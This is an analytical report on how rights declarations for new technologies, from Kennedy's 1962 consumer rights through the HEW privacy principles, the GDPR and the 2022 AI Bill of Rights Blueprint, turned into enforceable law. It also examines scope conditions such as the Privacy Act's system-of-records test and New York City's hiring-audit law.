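# How rights declarations for new technologies fared in courts and agencies, and what that implies for AI obligations

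## Four declarations of rights and the laws that followed

A rights declaration is a public statement that people hold certain rights against the makers or users of a technology, whether or not it binds anyone. Governments have issued several when a technology spread faster than the law around it. President John F. Kennedy listed four rights of consumers in 1962, when new drugs, packaged foods and household appliances were filling American shops. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) drew up five principles for computer records about people, which lawyers now call the Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs). The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. In 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles for automated systems.

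These texts differ in legal force. A president can ask Congress for laws in a message, but the message itself changes nobody's legal duties. The HEW committee was a panel of experts that could only make recommendations. An EU regulation directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass laws to carry it out. The Blueprint is a policy white paper and is not legally binding.

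Laws, regulators and court rulings followed some of these declarations, but hardly any followed others. A framework here means a declaration and the laws, regulators and rulings that carry it out. The question is which features of a framework let people enforce its rights, and what that implies for the AI laws of 2024 to 2027, whose drafters faced many of the same choices.

### Consumer goods and computer records

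Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on Protecting the Consumer Interest* (1962) blamed "the march of technology" for making shopping harder and much existing law out of date. A typical supermarket stocked about 1,500 food items before the Second World War and over 6,000 by 1962. Nine in ten prescriptions were for drugs unknown twenty years earlier. Kennedy wrote that the housewife had to be "an amateur electrician, mechanic, chemist, toxicologist, dietitian, and mathematician" but rarely had the information she needed for these tasks.

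The first of Kennedy's four consumer rights, the right to safety, meant protection against goods hazardous to health or life. The right to be informed meant protection against fraud and misleading advertising or labelling, and access to the facts a buyer needs for a sensible choice. The right to choose meant a variety of products at competitive prices or, where regulation had replaced competition, satisfactory quality at a fair price. Unlike the others, the right to be heard was a claim on the government, not on manufacturers. Consumers should get "full and sympathetic consideration" when officials make policy, and fair and prompt treatment in administrative tribunals.

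Most of the message is about programmes and bills. Manufacturers could then sell a new drug without first proving that it worked. Over 20 percent of the new drugs listed in one reference publication since 1956 failed, when tested, to live up to at least one of their makers' claims. Kennedy asked Congress to require proof of effectiveness as well as safety before sale. He also asked for a law making lenders disclose the true cost of credit, citing a study in which used-car buyers paid 25 percent interest on average and very few knew it. His other requests concerned cosmetics testing, meat inspection, television sets that could receive all channels, and mergers. He promised to make recommendations on packaging later. Congress passed several of these measures within the decade.

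In 1972 Elliot Richardson, then Secretary of HEW, set up the committee behind the 1973 report because computerised files on individuals were multiplying in government and business, many of them in his own department. Frances Grommers, a physician, chaired it from May 1972 to January 1973, and Willis Ware, a researcher at the Rand Corporation, was chairman when it delivered its report. The members heard more than 100 witnesses from over 50 organisations. In the preface to HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, they admitted that many of them, probably most, had felt no urgency about the subject at the start. By the end they had concluded that computerisation was making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. The department released the report in July 1973, according to *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, a reference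 page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group.

The five principles, in paraphrase, are these:

1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. A person must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. A person must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
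4. A person must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
5. An organisation that keeps or uses such records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted Congress to turn these into a Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated personal data systems, public and private. A breach would bring civil and criminal penalties. Courts would be able to issue injunctions, and individuals would be able to sue, alone or as a class, for actual, liquidated and punitive damages plus legal fees.

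In *Safeguards for Privacy*, the report's third chapter, the members explained why they had rejected two bolder ideas. One was a general legal right to privacy. They thought it would add uncertainty without protection, because courts only decide the cases that reach them and few people sue a well-defended organisation unless they can show substantial damages. The other was a federal agency that would license every automated system holding personal data. They called this the strongest option, but they thought the systems were too numerous and varied, doubted that the public would support an agency of that size, and feared that licensing would hold back useful applications. They instead chose detailed duties enforceable through lawsuits.

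Congress acted quickly. The Senate passed its privacy bill on 21 November 1974 and the House passed its own on 11 December. Members reconciled the two informally because the session was about to close. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen 1975) matches each of the five principles to a provision of the Act. Federal agencies must publish notices of their record systems, let people see and copy their own files, obtain written consent before disclosing data for incompatible uses, handle requests for correction, and keep information accurate and secure. These duties apply only to federal agencies, although the committee had wanted to cover the private sector too. A federal commission reviewed the Act's workings in 1977. *Fair Information Practices* (Gellman 2025), a history of the principles, treats them as the policy basis for many national privacy laws and dates international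 agreement on them to the late 1970s.

### Personal data and automated decisions

The European Union adopted the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) on 27 April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive. In the preamble, legislators pointed to rapid technological change and to the growing scale on which companies and public authorities collect and share personal data. Under the regulation, personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, and most duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data.

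Several of the rights closely resemble the 1973 principles. People can make an access request to see the data an organisation holds about them, and the controller normally has one month to respond. They can have errors corrected. Controllers must tell people what they are collecting and why, and must not reuse the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Other rights go beyond the HEW list. In certain circumstances a person can have data erased, restrict its use, object to its use, or carry a copy to another provider. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a controller relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

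The duties apply whether or not anyone makes a request. A controller needs one of six legal grounds before it processes any personal data. It must be able to demonstrate its compliance, build data protection into the design of its systems, keep data secure, and report data breaches. Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent national regulator that receives complaints and can impose fines. Fines for violating the basic principles or people's rights can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other violations is half that. The EU provided for both lawsuits and regulators, whereas the 1973 committee had relied on lawsuits instead of a new regulator.

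The text may soon change. In October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the EU's data rules, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (White House OSTP, 2022) on 4 October 2022, after a year of consultation. Its summary describes how tools for patient care had already proved unsafe or biased, and how algorithms used in hiring and credit decisions had reproduced old inequities. The announcement by three OSTP officials, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), reports that older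 Americans had lost health benefits after a change to an algorithm and that police had wrongly arrested fathers on the basis of facial recognition.

The five principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. The last means that a person should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach someone who can fix a problem. A technical companion gives practical steps for each principle. The document is not binding, and an opening disclaimer from the White House OSTP states that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* (Winters, 2022) quotes a further statement that it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, but still recommends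 the text as a working guide.

| Declaration | Issuer and date | Kind of text | Technology behind it | Main laws and orders that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer rights | President Kennedy, 15 March 1962 | Presidential message | New drugs, packaged foods, household appliances | Drug Amendments (1962), All-Channel Receiver Act (1962), Fair Packaging and Labeling Act (1966), Truth in Lending Act (1968) |
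| Fair Information Practice Principles | HEW advisory committee, July 1973 | Expert report | Computer records about people | Privacy Act (1974) |
| GDPR | European Parliament and Council, 27 April 2016 | Directly binding regulation | Mass collection and sharing of personal data | Itself a law, in application since 25 May 2018 |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | White House OSTP, 4 October 2022 | White paper | Algorithms in health care, hiring, credit and policing | Executive Order 14110 (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |

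The last column shows the order of events, but the declarations did not necessarily cause all the laws that followed. Kennedy credited Senate investigations of drugs, lending and packaging that were under way before he sent his message. Bushkin and Schaen trace the Privacy Act back to House hearings in 1965, eight years before the HEW report.

### Four legal terms

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what someone must do, from standards, which leave a regulator or court to judge that afterwards. The GDPR contains both. Its requirement that a controller normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a data breach is a rule, and its requirement that a controller keep data secure by "appropriate" measures is a standard.

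A private right of action lets individuals sue over a violation of a statute without waiting for a public authority to act. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, for example, anyone who suffers financial or other damage from an infringement can claim compensation from the company responsible.

US federal courts require a plaintiff to have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Lack of standing can defeat a lawsuit even where a statute permits one. Someone would probably lack standing if a company illegally kept their old postcode in a file that nobody opened.

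The party with the burden of proof must show safety or harm, and loses if the evidence is missing. Kennedy asked Congress to put this burden on manufacturers by requiring them to prove a drug effective before selling it, so that a drug with no good evidence either way would stay off the market.

### Enforcement, compliance and effect

Enforcement is what authorities did, compliance is what the regulated parties did, and effect is what changed for the people whom the law protects. The case of Clearview AI shows that inferring one from another, usually by counting fines, can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

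Clearview is a US company that collects photographs from websites, including social networks, and sells police forces a search engine that finds a person from a picture. In October 2022 the French supervisory authority fined it €20 million. The authority also ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it held after answering outstanding access requests. Clearview had two months to prove that it had complied, but it sent nothing. In April 2023 the authority added a €5.2 million penalty. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, republished the authority's notice of this penalty as *Facial recognition* (2023).

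Italy's regulator had also fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. Three years later, the fine was unpaid and the data were still on Clearview's servers, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). In September 2024 the Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million and, as Fortune (2024) reported, warned of up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. The French, Italian and Dutch sanctions total €75.7 million.

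Clearview's chief legal officer told Biometric Update that the company has no place of business or customers in the EU, is not subject to the GDPR, and regards the Dutch decision as unenforceable. The regulators disagree because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people inside the EU. Clearview did stop selling in Europe, where it had never done much business, but CPO Magazine's *Dutch Regulator Hits Clearview AI With Large GDPR Fine* dates its departure to 2021 or earlier, before any of these fines. The regulators, however, wanted it to stop collecting and keeping faces.

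Enforcement against Clearview AI was heavy. The only French evidence on compliance is silence, which proves little by itself. But according to the Italian report, the data had not been deleted, so an Italian whose face was in the database in 2022 was still in it in 2025. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed a criminal complaint that could expose executives to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). In Britain, the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for October 2026 on a £7.5 million fine. That case depends on how far UK data law reaches abroad, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

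Compliance can also rise without showing up in enforcement statistics, for example when a company changes its practices because its lawyers fear a fine. Or a company may answer every access request on time but send files that recipients cannot understand, which could pass for compliance and leave those people no better off.

### Seven design features

The frameworks that grew out of these four texts vary along seven features of design:

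1. Legal force is whether a text binds anyone. The GDPR does and the Blueprint does not.
2. Scope is the range of systems, records or decisions that a duty covers. The legal test that decides this in a given case is the scope condition.
3. Precision is the mix of rules and standards.
4. Burden of proof, as a feature, is the choice of who has to produce the evidence, and whether before or after a product reaches the public.
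5. Remedy is what a person can obtain after a violation, and whether they can go to court for it themselves.
6. Regulator stands for the public authority in charge, if there is one, with its independence, its staff and its power to fine.
7. Default is what happens when the protected person does nothing. The right of access helps only those who send a request, whereas the GDPR's security duty covers everyone in the file.

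## What a declaration achieves with and without a statute

A text has legal force when it changes what someone must do, so that a court or another authority can act if they fail to do it. It has influence when people behave differently because of it. A text can have one without the other. Clearview AI still held images of Italians' faces three years after Italy fined it under a binding regulation, while a company may follow a voluntary code closely because its customers ask for it. A lawyer can establish legal force fairly easily by reading the text and the law behind it. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what people would have done without the text.

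Some policies also have more legal force than others. Congress can bind private companies by statute and let individuals sue them. An executive order mostly binds the president's own departments, and the next president can quickly revoke it. A white paper binds nobody. US federal agencies have had AI policy in all three forms since 2020, so they are a good place to compare the three.

### The Blueprint's first year

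In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) examined whether federal departments had followed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in October 2022. Starting in October 2023, they searched the public records of all 15 departments for any mention of the Blueprint by name and for work since its publication that fitted at least one of its five principles.

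Five departments had named it: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve, including those five, had done work that fitted a principle. (The second count is slightly loose. Twelve out of fifteen leaves three, and a footnote lists only Interior and Transportation as exceptions.)

Much of that work had begun before the Blueprint. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, proposed ethical principles for military AI in October 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a handbook on trustworthy AI that September. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, started on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021. The Energy Department released a playbook for managing AI risks two months before the Blueprint.

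Some work was new. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and three other agencies issued a joint statement on discrimination by automated systems in April 2023, and the Education Department published recommendations on AI in teaching a month later. Lage and colleagues could not tie either to the Blueprint. They thought existing executive orders and the public alarm after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 probably mattered more. Treasury, for instance, appointed a Responsible AI Official in December 2022 as part of its plan to comply with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump had signed two years earlier.

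They concluded that the Blueprint's impact on the departments was "limited to non-existent". That conclusion is hard to support from public records alone. The researchers themselves pointed out that an official who took advice from the Blueprint had no reason to record it, and they did not systematically cover the departments' sub-units, independent agencies or private companies. The comparison with Executive Order 13960 is better evidence. That order was also largely a list of principles for trustworthy AI, but the president had told agencies to act on it, and departments cited it as their reason for acting.

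### An order, a memo and a new president

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB issued them as a memo on 28 March 2024. One commenter on the draft had doubted that OMB could make agencies switch off non-compliant systems. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that Congress had given it this power in two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to send agencies a memo on their use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 directs OMB to address privacy and other concerns, and requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems.

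OMB's memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied mainly to AI it classed as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. By 1 December 2024 an agency had to make each such system meet a list of minimum practices or stop using it. The agency had to test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups. It had to tell people when the AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits, and give them a way to reach a human who could reconsider. Where practicable, it also had to let people opt out of the AI.

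This made most of the Blueprint binding on one very large user of AI, the federal government, but left many gaps. OMB excluded national security systems. An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a required practice by arguing in writing that following it would raise overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. Some commenters asked OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit in advance to any such penalty.

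President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, but the memo stayed in force. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), the revocation cancelled the order but not what agencies had already done under it. Three days later Trump ordered a review of those inherited policies, and on 3 April OMB replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). According to a footnote in the new memo, the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". The new administration could therefore rewrite the policy but could not drop it. Congress had specified much less about what the policy should contain.

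In the 2025 memo OMB merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI, with a nearly identical test, and gave agencies a year to comply or stop. The individual duties fared unevenly:

| Duty | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system before use | Yes | Yes |
| Write an impact assessment and get an independent review | Yes | Yes, and an official must sign to accept the risk |
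| Monitor the system and train its operators | Yes | Yes |
| Check for worse results in some demographic groups | Yes, and mitigate harmful disparities | No, but the assessment must cover data on protected classes and planned steps against harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Tell people about an AI-based decision against them | Yes | No |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human | Where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilot projects, when possible |
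| Offer human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |

The new memo's duties on an agency's internal management are similar to the old ones, as Brookings, a Washington think tank, said of the guidance as a whole. Most of the duties that the new memo dropped are ones an affected person would notice. In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, asked OMB to keep the notice to "negatively affected individuals", and a month later OMB left it out. People can still appeal, but someone who never learns that software was involved will find it harder to know what to contest. Other laws may entitle them to notice of the decision, as OMB stressed in 2024, but not necessarily to be told that an AI system was behind it. OMB also states in the 2025 memo that it creates no rights or obligations for the public, so someone whom an agency wrongly refuses could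 not expect to win a lawsuit based on the memo alone.

### What agencies did with these duties

The AI inventories are the best public evidence on compliance. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the government-wide lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. The lists have no lasting identifiers, so the researchers matched systems across years by title and description. Software proposed the less obvious matches, and one of the researchers reviewed them. They found 272 systems that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and listed again in 2025. Agencies classed 228 of these as high-impact in 2025. They did not do so for the other 44, about one in six, and no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them.

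Agencies gave few specific reasons for their classifications. An agency had to justify putting a system in the intermediate category of "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", but it did not have to explain moving a system straight to "not high-impact". Agencies gave no explanation for 18 of the 28 systems they moved straight there. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the intermediate category, and it only restated the definition. Two of the department's offices listed PATTERN, a tool that scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending, but only one classed it as high-impact.

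Some of these reclassifications may well be correct, but the published entries rarely contain enough for an outsider to judge. Das and colleagues had only the agencies' own accounts to work from, and their matching will have missed some systems that agencies had renamed. They also found changes to entries that matter to the people concerned. For example, Homeland Security used a tool called Hurricane Score in managing immigration cases. In 2024 it reported an established process for contesting an outcome, but in 2025 it reported that the law precluded an appeal, and did not explain the change. It retired the tool in July 2026.

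Reporters contacted 28 agencies when the compliance deadline arrived on 3 April 2026, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed response. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use and moved four others back to pre-deployment or into retirement, where the duties do not apply. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at its Oak Ridge laboratory as not high-impact. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact system. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted an update, although Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days.

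The memos led several agencies to document their systems and to pause or retire some of them, which is more than Lage and colleagues could attribute to the Blueprint. Two departments with a great deal of power over individuals did not respond on time, and OMB had set no penalty for lateness. Nobody seems to have measured the memos' effect on people subject to AI-based decisions, for example by counting those who appealed and won.

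### Kennedy's requests to Congress

President Kennedy's 1962 message on consumer rights had no more legal force than the Blueprint, but he attached a list of things for Congress to do. Kennedy usually specified the power he wanted and often the agency that should hold it. He wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce disclosure of credit costs, for example, and he backed a television bill that was already before Congress. Six of his main concerns turned out as follows:

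| What Kennedy wanted in March 1962 | What Congress did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Television sets that receive all channels | All-Channel Receiver Act | July 1962 |
| Proof that new drugs work, before sale | Drug Amendments | October 1962 |
| Clearer packaging (he promised proposals later) | Fair Packaging and Labeling Act | November 1966 |
| Inspection of all slaughtered meat, including meat that stays within one state | Wholesome Meat Act, under which states could do the inspecting if they matched federal standards | December 1967 |
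| Disclosure of the true cost of credit | Truth in Lending Act | May 1968 |
| Proof that cosmetics are safe, before sale | No such law; under a 2022 act, makers must keep evidence of safety on file | Never |

Meeting five of six requests in a little over six years is a good record. Congress did not meet two smaller requests until 1976. That year it required evidence of effectiveness for the riskiest medical devices, which Kennedy had grouped with drugs, and required companies to notify the antitrust authorities before large mergers.

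It is less clear how much credit Kennedy's message deserves. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until the summer of 1962. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and that a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the US market. Congress passed the drug law within months, without a dissenting vote. Truth in lending had no such scandal behind it. Senator Paul Douglas introduced a bill in 1960, and Kennedy publicly backed the idea in 1962, but Congress did not pass a law until 1968, after Douglas had lost his seat. Kennedy also asked Congress to act on cosmetics, writing that thousands of women had suffered burns and other injuries from untested or poorly tested products, but Congress never required proof of safety before sale.

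Congress passed a car safety law in 1966 even though Kennedy had not asked for one. He had asked two departments to review car design with the manufacturers and told Congress that more legislation "does not appear required at this time". The law followed Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the revelation that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him.

The right to be heard did worst. Kennedy tried to put it into effect himself, by telling the Council of Economic Advisers to create a Consumers' Advisory Council and the heads of relevant agencies to appoint a special assistant for consumer matters. A later president could undo either instruction. Through most of the 1970s, consumer advocates campaigned for a permanent federal agency that would argue the consumer's side before other regulators. Each chamber passed a version of the bill at some point, but the House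 voted it down by 227 to 189 in February 1978, and the proposal never recovered.

### The privacy bill of rights of 2012

Fifty years after Kennedy, President Obama also asked Congress to put a set of consumer rights into law, but Congress did not do so. The White House published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in February 2012, with seven principles: individual control, transparency, respect for the context in which people gave their data, security, access and accuracy, limits on collection, and accountability. These updated the Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973 and applied them to private companies, which Congress had left out of the Privacy Act. The administration did not publish a draft bill until February 2015. Industry groups thought the draft too burdensome, privacy groups thought it too weak, and neither chamber voted on it.

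The administration had a second plan that did not depend on Congress. The Commerce Department would bring companies and advocates together to write voluntary codes of conduct. If a company publicly adopted a code and then broke it, the FTC could treat that as deceiving its customers. The first talks produced a code on privacy notices in mobile apps in 2013. In 2015, consumer groups walked out of the talks on facial recognition because industry representatives would not accept a general rule that companies need consent before using the technology to identify someone.

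Any explanation of why 2012 went so differently from 1962 is partly guesswork. On drugs, credit and packaging, Kennedy had a senator who was already working on the problem, though Obama's request also had sympathisers in Congress, since Senators John Kerry and John McCain had introduced a privacy bill in 2011. Obama also asked for one broad law covering most companies that handled personal data, so he faced opposition from many industries at once, whereas Kennedy made separate requests that could each pass or fail on their own.

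### Declarations as a source of words

Supporters of non-binding declarations can reply that declarations work mainly indirectly, by supplying words that legislators use later. The 1973 principles are the strongest example, since each has a counterpart in the Privacy Act that Congress passed the following year.

Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim for the Blueprint in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, writing that Executive Order 14110 and OMB's guidance "built on" it. They don't test this, and one of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the Blueprint at the White House. OMB's 2024 memo set out the minimum practices and mentioned the Blueprint only as one of several optional sources of further practices, alongside NIST's framework and international standards.

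The wording is better evidence of the Blueprint's influence. The Blueprint says people should have "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation process" if they want to "appeal or contest" an automated system's impacts on them. In the 2024 memo, OMB told agencies to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy" through "a fallback and escalation system" for anyone who would like to "appeal or contest" the AI's negative impacts. The memo's wording must have come from the Blueprint or from something copied from it. The definition of algorithmic discrimination reached the memo indirectly. In the Blueprint it means unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavour people because of race, sex or another protected trait. Biden put almost the same definition into an executive order on racial equity in February 2023, and OMB adopted it from there.

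The evidence is weaker outside the federal government. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an early state law on AI, defines algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours a protected group. That wording is close to the Blueprint's. But the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), which tracks such laws, found that the Colorado bill closely followed one from Connecticut. The Connecticut drafters may have taken their wording from the Blueprint or from ordinary US discrimination law, in which "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" have been standard terms for decades.

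Even a phrase plainly copied from a declaration does not show that the declaration caused the duty. The Blueprint, the executive order and the 2024 memo all came out of the same White House within eighteen months, and officials who wanted appeals and opt-outs might have put them into the memo without the Blueprint. The change of president in 2025 provides a rough test. Officials with no attachment to the Blueprint kept the duties to test and monitor, which Trump's own 2020 order had already called for in general terms. They dropped individual notice, the general opt-out and the checks for group disparities, which were much closer to the Blueprint. Human appeals fit this pattern less well, since they survived, although without the words "fallback and escalation".

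This suggests that the Blueprint added to federal policy, but that the next administration could undo that without Congress. Kennedy's drug request has lasted longer. Manufacturers still have to show that a new drug works before selling it in the United States, and only another statute could remove that requirement.

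## The condition that makes a duty apply

A binding law helps people only in cases that meet its scope condition, the test of whether a duty applies to a given system, record or decision. For example, when federal agencies reclassified 44 AI systems in 2025, OMB's testing and monitoring requirements no longer applied to them.

A strong duty changes little if the people it binds can easily avoid the condition that triggers it. Suppose a city fines employers $1,000 for each unaudited hiring program, but only where the program's score counts for more than half of the decision. An employer who doesn't want to pay for an audit can legally lower the score's weight to 49 percent and keep using the program. Raising the fine to $10,000 would give the employer a stronger reason to do this and leave applicants no better off.

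How easily a party can avoid a duty depends largely on who controls the facts in the condition and who decides whether the condition is met. Federal agencies control how they file their records. Employers in New York City judge for themselves whether the city's law on hiring software applies to them. A European lender can put a human at the end of an automated process.

### Records that an agency looks up by name

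The Privacy Act of 1974 defines a "record" broadly, as any information about a person that a federal agency keeps with their name or another identifier. But most of the Act's duties apply only to a "system of records", a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name or by an identifier such as a Social Security number. These duties therefore depend on how staff actually look things up. Suppose someone complains about a building inspector. If staff look up the complaint by the inspector's name, the inspector can ask to see it. If they look it up by the building's address, the inspector has no such right under the Act, even if a clerk could find it in a minute.

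Congress chose the narrower test to spare agencies work, according to *The Relationship Between Citizen and Government* (1977), by the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which reviewed the Act that year. Willis Ware of the HEW committee was the commission's vice-chairman. Its staff corresponded with agency heads and privacy officials, read agencies' annual reports, ran workshops and held hundreds of interviews, and its members heard testimony. The evidence therefore came largely from the agencies themselves, and from the Act's first two years.

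The members reached three general conclusions. The Act was a large step forward but had not brought the public the expected benefits. Compliance was hard to assess because parts of the Act were ambiguous, but on balance it was "neither deplorable nor exemplary". The Act also ignored or barely touched some major questions about personal records. The members thought the system-of-records test was a central problem. They compared it to an on/off switch, because a record that fails the test loses all of the Act's protections.

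*The Privacy Act of 1974*, an appendix volume from the Privacy Protection Study Commission, gives two examples. When a Congressman recommended a job candidate, the Interior Department filed the candidate's records under the Congressman's name, so the candidate fell outside the Act. The Maritime Administration filed information on directors of shipbuilding firms by shipyard and contract. Both practices were legal. The commission did not accuse either agency of choosing its filing order to escape the Act, and an official who deals with Congress all day might naturally file by Congressman. Whatever the reason for the filing order, the candidates had no right to see their files.

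The test suited paper files, which clerks find by their labels. Computers let agencies search by characteristics instead. Veterans Administration officials testified that they had produced lists of names for another agency by searching on psychiatric diagnosis, age and several other attributes. Such a search can intrude on far more people than looking up one veteran by name, yet a database searched only this way would not have been a system of records. In 1975 agencies still ran 73 percent of their systems entirely by hand, but the other 27 percent held more than 81 percent of the records.

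The test also covered records that hardly anyone worried about. Read literally, it included State Department lists of blood donors and parking spaces, which the department decided to leave out. Some agencies voluntarily extended the Act's protections to records the test did not cover. The General Services Administration let employees see information about promotions even though it filed this by vacancy number. The Interior Department told duck hunters how it might use their reports on the birds they had shot, although it did not file the reports by name. It gave this notice because about ten times a year it gave law enforcement officials the names of hunters who had reported shooting an endangered species.

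Agencies could also exempt whole systems, mostly for law enforcement, and claimed exemptions for 889 of the first 6,723 systems. To exempt any part of its criminal investigation system, the Secret Service had to exempt all of it, including arrest and sentencing histories that the commission thought people could safely see. The Act also covered contractors that ran a system of records for an agency but not organisations that did the same work on a grant, a distinction many agency staff considered artificial.

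The commission proposed abandoning the system-of-records test and introducing a new term, "accessible record", for anything about a person that an agency could find without unreasonable expense, either through its usual procedures or because the person could say where to look. Agencies would not have to build new indexes. Each duty would have its own condition. For example, people could see accessible records, while the right to sue could extend to any identifiable record whose misuse had injured someone. This would have brought the Congressmen's candidates within the Act, since a candidate could easily have told the Interior Department which Congressman to look under.

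Congress did not adopt the proposal, and the system-of-records test is still in the statute. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a database that can be searched by name does not fall under the Act unless the agency's staff search it that way in practice.

### Employers who judge their own coverage

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that uses such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the software. Fines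 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Auditors compare groups by an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city sets no minimum, but a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign in federal discrimination law.

Two employers can use the same software and have different obligations, because the condition depends on how much weight each gives to the software's score. Only the employer knows that weight. It does not have to register the tool or file its reasons for concluding that the law does not apply, and nobody has a formal way to challenge that conclusion.

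*Null Compliance* (2024) measured the result with the help of 155 students at Cornell University. In October and November 2023, the students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings. Among 391 employers, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted reports and 12 had posted notices. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

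The students found no posted report for about 95 percent of these employers, but the researchers explain why nobody can know how many of them broke the law. An employer without a posted report may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way that falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept the result private, or put the report somewhere the students did not find. Some of these employers are violating the law and others are not. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an observer can count the employers who have complied but cannot tell which of the others should have. They could not calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

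Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. Another posted an audit report but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Some employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to fall outside the city's definition.

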